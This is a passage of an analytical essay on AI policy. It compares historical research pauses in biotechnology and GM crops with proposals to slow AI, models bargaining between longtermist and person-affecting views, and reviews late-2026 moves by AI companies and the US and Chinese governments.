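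Some countries had their own bans. In the United States, Congress has used its annual spending laws since 2015 to stop regulators from considering trials that use edited embryos. The clause expires every year, and Congress has kept renewing it. The practice has stayed rare without a global moratorium, though it is hard to tell how much this is due to law and how much to the technique still being unsafe.

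The European Union stopped approving new genetically modified crops after October 1998, although no law required it to. The following June, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing modified food. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. New rules took effect in April 2004, and in May the European Commission approved a modified sweetcorn for import, ending a halt of about five and a half years. A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the halt had caused undue delay.

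But the EU resumed approvals mostly for imports. European farmers have since grown almost no genetically modified crops except one insect-resistant maize approved before the halt. In 2015 the EU let member countries ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, and more than half of them did.

| Pause | Who called it | Stated end | Actual length | What followed | Who went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
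| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | 11 biologists | Hazards evaluated, questions partly resolved | 7 months to Asilomar, 23 to the guidelines | NIH guidelines | Nobody known |
| H5N1 transmission, 2012 | 40 flu researchers | 60 days | 12 months | National reviews, then American funding rules | Nobody known |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | US government | A new policy | 38 months | Review of each project | Some projects, with NIH's approval |
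| Gain-of-function order, 2025 | White House | A new policy, due in 120 days | 17 months so far | Funding ban for the most dangerous work, review for the rest | Private work is mostly exempt |
| Heritable editing, 2019 call | 18 scientists and ethicists | Perhaps five years | Never formally adopted | A ten-year call in 2025 | He Jiankui, the year before |
| EU modified crops, 1998 | Five governments, informally | Labelling and tracing rules | About 5½ years | New EU laws, national bans on growing | Farmers could still grow earlier approvals |

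### Why the pauses overran

Neither of the deadlines in the table held. The bird flu pause lasted six times as long as announced, and the 2025 order's replacement policy took almost four times as long as planned. Both were only about ten months late, though, and the implications for AI depend heavily on whether one applies the ratio or the number of months. With the running example's figures, a 4.2-year pause that ran ten months late would reduce the expected years of each person now alive by about seven, from 1,166. A pause that ran almost four times as long as planned would last more than 15 years and leave them about 960 expected years, well below the 1,120 they could expect from an immediate launch. These calculations are new, and two late deadlines are little evidence for choosing between them.

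The pauses on recombinant DNA, gain-of-function funding and European crops lasted mostly because officials or scientists had to write rules. Each ended when the rules were finished, and none depended on a measurement showing that the danger had fallen below some level. Evidence that ordinary recombinant DNA work was safer than people had feared came largely after 1976, and NIH then relaxed its guidelines in stages. Biotechnology therefore offers several precedents for a pause that ends when an inspectorate exists, but little precedent for a conditional pause that ends when a measured risk reaches 9.8% or 0.45%.

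This suggests drafting the replacement rules before the pause begins, which is sensible but would not have helped in 2025, when the government had a finished policy and a new president didn't want it. A four-year deal on AI would outlast at least one American presidential term, and probably more than one set of officials who understood the reasons for its provisions.

The pauses also tended to leave permanent restrictions behind. The clearest cases are the restrictions on American funding for the most dangerous pathogen work and on planting new crops in most of Europe. The American clause on embryos, which is renewed every year, is a milder case. No pause in the table collapsed early once it had begun. This gives some support to Bostrom's fear that a brief halt could become a ban, although the table could easily have missed pauses that collapsed within a week, because they leave few records.

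Having few experts made these pauses easier to arrange. Eight people meeting at MIT could start the recombinant DNA pause because they knew most of the laboratories able to do the work, and those laboratories mostly depended on a handful of public funders. The same was true of the 40 flu researchers. He Jiankui, though, needed only a small team and willing patients to break a norm that nearly all his colleagues accepted. A small group that polices itself also has a conflict of interest. Fouchier and Kawaoka helped to call the flu pause, argued publicly for ending it and then signed the letter that did so, much as AI developers have decided for themselves when to end their pauses.

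### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

The 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause on training the largest AI models cited in support earlier pauses on dangerous technologies, including human cloning, the editing of inherited genes and gain-of-function research. Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, had studied Asilomar in 2015 as a possible precedent for managing AI risk. Her essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) disputes the common view that people never hold back a valuable technology, and lists genetic modification and recombinant DNA among many cases where they did.

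The best objection comes from Berg himself, in a 2008 essay for *Nature* on the lessons of Asilomar. He wrote that most recombinant DNA researchers in the 1970s worked in public institutions and could speak freely. By 2008 many biologists worked for companies that put commercial interests first, and he thought that once corporate scientists dominated a field it would be too late to copy Asilomar. He was writing about biology, but companies already dominate the development of the most capable AI systems. In 1975, by contrast, the *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) recorded that the new techniques had no practical application yet. Genentech, the first big company built on them, was founded in 1976.

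Europe's halt on genetically modified crops is the better guide to a pause that costs companies money. Rival governments complained to a trade tribunal and won, though the ruling came after the halt had ended. A country that paused AI development on its own might face similar pressure, and it would have more to lose than crop sales if its rivals did not pause too.

Computing work is harder to control than laboratory work in some ways and easier in others. A trained model can be copied in minutes, whereas handling a dangerous virus takes skilled people and a secure building. The 2026 American policy exempts purely computational biology unless it involves a foreign institution or person on a government list. But training the largest models takes enormous data centres, which are much easier to find than He Jiankui's experiment was. Detection would become harder if better algorithms let people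 train dangerous systems on ordinary computers, as Scott Alexander expects.

The largest difference relevant to a bargain between the two moral views is how much patients lost from the delay. Engineered bacteria eventually made human insulin, which American regulators approved in 1982, but diabetics already had insulin from pigs and cattle, so a delay of up to two years in the 1970s probably caused few deaths. The Los Angeles Times' *Controversial bird flu research to resume* did report Kawaoka's argument that stopping the flu research was "really putting us in danger". He meant that a pandemic might come anyway and that his work might help to spot it.

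Grace raises a harder case, strep A, a bacterium that kills roughly half a million people a year. An American rule barred strep A material from vaccines from 1979 until 2005. Even on the generous assumption that the rule prevented a vaccine that would have saved everyone strep A kills, the loss would be less than 1% of the 62 million yearly deaths from all causes that a successful superintelligence might, on Bostrom's assumptions, have prevented. There was still no licensed vaccine two decades after the rule ended, so the rule may not have been the main obstacle.

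So hardly anyone in these cases expected to die because of the delay. Researchers gave up some months of work, and seed companies gave up sales. A long pause on AI would have to survive much more determined opposition than any of these pauses met, from people with a better claim to sympathy.

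## Can a model of one mind's uncertainty guide bargaining among real AI factions?

The Nash dates in the running example come from a method for one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Companies, governments and campaigners could use the same arithmetic to bargain over the pace of AI, but its inputs would mean something different.

### What changes when the parties are people

A person weighs each view by their credence in it, whereas a faction's weight in bargaining is its power, which comes from control of chips, money, votes or armies. If the fallback is immediate launch, someone with 10% credence in longtermism should support a delay of 3.4 years. Longtermists with 10% of the bargaining power would get the same delay, but its length would depend on who owns the data centres, which is no reason to think it right.

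One person also works from a single set of forecasts and cannot bluff herself, whereas factions have private information and can misstate it. In November 2026 OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival developers followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The company proposed setting thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word in a text. But OpenAI calculates its figures with internal code that outsiders cannot check, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between developers. A company could therefore understate its progress and keep racing while appearing to comply with an agreement.

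People who will be born in 2200 cannot vote, strike or withhold chips. Their lack of power does not reduce the weight of a longtermist view in one person's deliberation, but in politics they depend on living people who may have other priorities. Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016, but the office can only advise and review. Bostrom recalls that colleagues at his former institute, including Toby Ord, tried to get British policymakers to consider future generations a little more and made very limited progress.

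Real negotiations also include parties that hold neither moral view. A company may want speed for profit, and a government may want to stay ahead of a rival. Suppose the running example has a third party that always prefers a shorter delay. If the fallback is an immediate launch and everyone has a veto, that party will refuse any delay, and the 4.2-year deal fails. If the fallback is a lottery in which each of the three has an equal chance of setting the date, and the third party loses the same amount from every year of delay, the agreed delay is about 4.5 years instead of 8.2. (These figures and the others for the example below are new calculations.) A party that wants profit may at least accept money in place of speed.

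### How much of the dispute is about future people?

If most people who disagree about AI hold the same values, a moral compromise would settle little. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tested whether they do, using 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many leading technologists and scientists. They used several language models to break each guest's argument about AI into its premises and label each one as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgment. For existential risk, they compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments, and the conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of them. They then used the models to look for the root disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else.

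| Kind of root disagreement about existential risk | Share |
|---|---|
| Causal claims, such as whether people could recover from a failure | 40.1% |
| Forecasts, such as how gradually AI will improve | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% |
| Value judgments | 11.1% |

Yann LeCun, an AI scientist, thinks developers can manage the risk step by step, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety work to keep up and whether many well-behaved systems could contain a bad one.

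The study is limited because speakers left about 43% of the value judgments unstated, so the models had to infer them. More importantly, the arguments concern how dangerous AI is, and two people can agree on that and still disagree about how long to wait. A longtermist and a person-affecting thinker can also both say "extinction is unacceptable", since extinction would kill everyone now alive. Koçak and colleagues have therefore shown that population ethics seldom comes up in these arguments, but not that it would make no difference if the speakers had to choose a date.

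The running example suggests that it would make a large difference, but so would the forecasts. The table gives the best delay for each moral view at two estimates of the risk of launching today.

| | Risk today is 2% | Risk today is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | none | 7.3 years |
| Longtermists | 6.7 years | 21.1 years |

A longtermist who puts the risk at 2% would launch slightly sooner than someone who cares only about the living and puts it at 50%. Someone who knew only their preferred launch dates could easily mistake which of them was the longtermist.

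Two studies, neither of which asked about AI, suggest that few members of the public hold either view in its pure form. For *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States about human extinction. People thought humanity should prevent it, but they did not generally see it as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that left enough survivors for humanity to recover. More people saw it that way when the researchers prompted them to consider the long-term consequences. In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Caviola and other colleagues found that people thought it good to create happy people, contrary to Narveson's slogan.

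*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, found that they also disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. But they broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks deserved higher priority.

### What governments owe their own citizens

Bostrom points out that governments do little for distant generations. He argues that "benefit currently existing citizens" describes their behaviour less badly than neutral concern for all possible future people does, though he doesn't claim that they follow any moral theory consistently. One critic replied with a thought experiment in which everyone becomes infertile but otherwise lives happily until they die. The critic was confident that nearly any elected politician would call this a catastrophe, although on a strict person-affecting view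 the absence of later generations is no loss in itself.

The critic is probably right about the politicians, but they might object for other reasons, such as the misery of childless couples or of a last generation with nobody to care for it.

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if they count only their own citizens. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, they start from the cost-benefit analysis that governments already use for matters such as road safety. It compares a policy's cost with what citizens would pay for its benefits. American agencies have usually valued preventing one death at $10 million or more. At $10 million, cutting the chance that everyone dies by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth about $3.4 trillion to Americans alone, since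 it would save 340,000 of them in expectation. (This sum is a simplified illustration and not theirs.)

Shulman and Thornley think the strong longtermist argument should not guide policy in a democracy, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people now alive. They therefore think longtermists should ask governments to base catastrophe policy on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they expect would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist policy. They also allow for modest extra spending, to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future people.

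This is a good reason to expect agreement on safety budgets, since it doesn't require agreement about population ethics. It is less useful for settling the date. Funding research reduces people's income somewhat, but a delay would mean that some of them die, and a cost-benefit analysis has to count those deaths too. The analysis would therefore recommend a date close to the one people now alive prefer, which longtermists would still find much too early.

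### Where the factions stood at the end of 2026

Hardly anyone with power over the pace of AI argued mainly about future generations. The clearest appeal to population ethics came from a defender of acceleration who replied to Bostrom's paper online. He said that giving weight to more than 10^23 potential people would turn billions of real ones into a rounding error, and called this a "ghastly moral stance". Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has also defended acceleration, partly because faster medical progress could benefit people alive now.

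Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, appealed to the same people when he called for slower progress in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. The dangers he listed, such as loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption, would also harm people alive today. He thought "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). He proposed permanent outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democracies, then a global effort. He also said a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

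Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk of xAI replied only "Dario is right", which doesn't commit him to any specific action.

Governments were less willing to slow down. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook", and the state-run Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and protect an American monopoly. These objections are about who leads, and a better theory of population ethics would not answer them.

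On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). "SI" stands for superintelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

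American and Chinese officials had meanwhile begun to talk about accidents, though neither government promised to slow AI development. In September the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to Bessent in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

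On 30 November the two leading American companies went further. Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. For everyone else, Amodei proposed a law under which public agencies or licensed testers could block a model's training or release. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor.

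Hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, with the limits rising as safety methods and human abilities improved. They said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Diario TI pointed out that the two companies differ mainly over who decides, since OpenAI relies on an agreement between developers and Anthropic on legislation.

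Reactions on the cautious side were mixed. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi accepted that careful work can make AI safer but called even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". He also objected that Anthropic's own race towards superintelligence encourages others to race.

### Which policies could both camps accept?

Amodei's extra year or two falls well inside the range where the two moral views agree. In the running example, a delay of one to two years would give people now alive 28 to 43 more expected years of life and raise humanity's chance of success from 80% to 84–87%. Both sides would gain from every additional month of delay until year 3.2, so they would have nothing to bargain over before then. This assumes that a year of slower progress is worth a full year of safety research.

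It also depends on the danger being substantial. If a launch today carried only a 2% risk, people now alive would lose about 55 expected years from a two-year delay, and humanity's chance of success would rise by only half a percentage point. Someone may therefore oppose Amodei's request because he thinks AI is fairly safe, because he cares only about people now alive, or both.

The next table lists policies that could appeal to both camps, with the reasons each might have and the main obstacles.

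| Policy | Reason for a longtermist | Reason for someone who counts only the living | Main obstacle in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators in each company | They may find dangers that the company missed or hid | They may show that an early launch is safe | Voluntary promises that companies can drop |
| Bigger safety budgets | Lower risk at any launch date | The same, without a longer wait | Less computing power for customers and new models |
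| A slowdown of a year or two | Lower risk of extinction | More expected years of life, if the danger is substantial | American and Chinese opposition |
| An alert channel and shared tests | Fewer misunderstandings in a crisis | Almost no delay to medical progress | No commitment to act on a warning |

The American refusal rests partly on the belief, possibly mistaken, that slowing down would shrink the lead over China. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Chinese developers are six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. They follow it partly by training on the outputs of American models. If American companies held back new models for six more months, their Chinese rivals would also lose about six months of material to learn from, so the gap might hardly change.

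The same analysis concludes that limiting American computing power would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. These estimates are rough, and holding back a finished model does not slow development inside the company. If the estimates are roughly right, though, some people who favour speed only because of China could accept a short slowdown without changing their values.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases where people accept the same decision for different reasons. The September deal between the United States and China is an unusually literal example. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical sentences from the two governments' announcements, except that the White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China's State Council calls them a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Each government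 could sign without adopting the other's vocabulary or aims.

Such agreements are easier to reach than agreements on values, but they last only as long as the two sides' different reasons support the same policy. In the example, that ends after 3.2 years. If the deal didn't mention this, the two sides would discover it when the stakes were highest. Amodei's support for a slowdown depends on China not catching up, so it could end well before 3.2 years if Chinese companies advanced faster than he expected.

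### Is a deal among the powerful a moral compromise?

A bargaining solution guarantees only that the parties to a deal do at least as well as they would without it, so everyone else can end up worse off. Two governments might agree on a date that suits their companies but leave out poor countries, whose people have as much to lose from a catastrophe and may wait longer for the cures. Xi warned in July that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices", though he was also promoting Chinese technology at the time.

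The negotiators are also unrepresentative. Trump is 80 and Xi is 73. By the earlier estimates, men their age who considered only their own lifespans would want little or no delay, while the median living person would want a delay of about 13 years. Nothing suggests that either leader thinks this way, but the rules of bargaining would not prevent it.

Company leaders have interests of their own. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public on 19 November, 11 days before Amodei asked for stricter laws, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Rules that a large company can afford may keep smaller ones out. A regulator that could block a dangerous model would still protect people, whatever Anthropic's motives for proposing it, but outsiders have good reason to examine the details.

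When factions bargain, Nash's formula bases the outcome on their existing power and threats, so calling the result a moral compromise would excuse any inequalities between them. A law passed by an elected legislature has a better claim to legitimacy than a private agreement between developers, because people who own no data centres have some say in it, though it would still bind foreigners and future people who had no vote.

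The model of one mind is more useful as a standard for judging such deals. A citizen who gives both moral views some credence can work out the delay she would support if everyone had equal power, then compare it with what the powerful offer. With equal credences and the lottery as her fallback, that delay was 8.2 years in the example, or 11.5 at a realistic death rate. Anthropic's six-week postponement would lower a 20% risk to about 19.5%. If she accepts the example's forecasts, she can conclude that six weeks is too short without first deciding how much future people count, because even the person-affecting view alone favors a delay of years.
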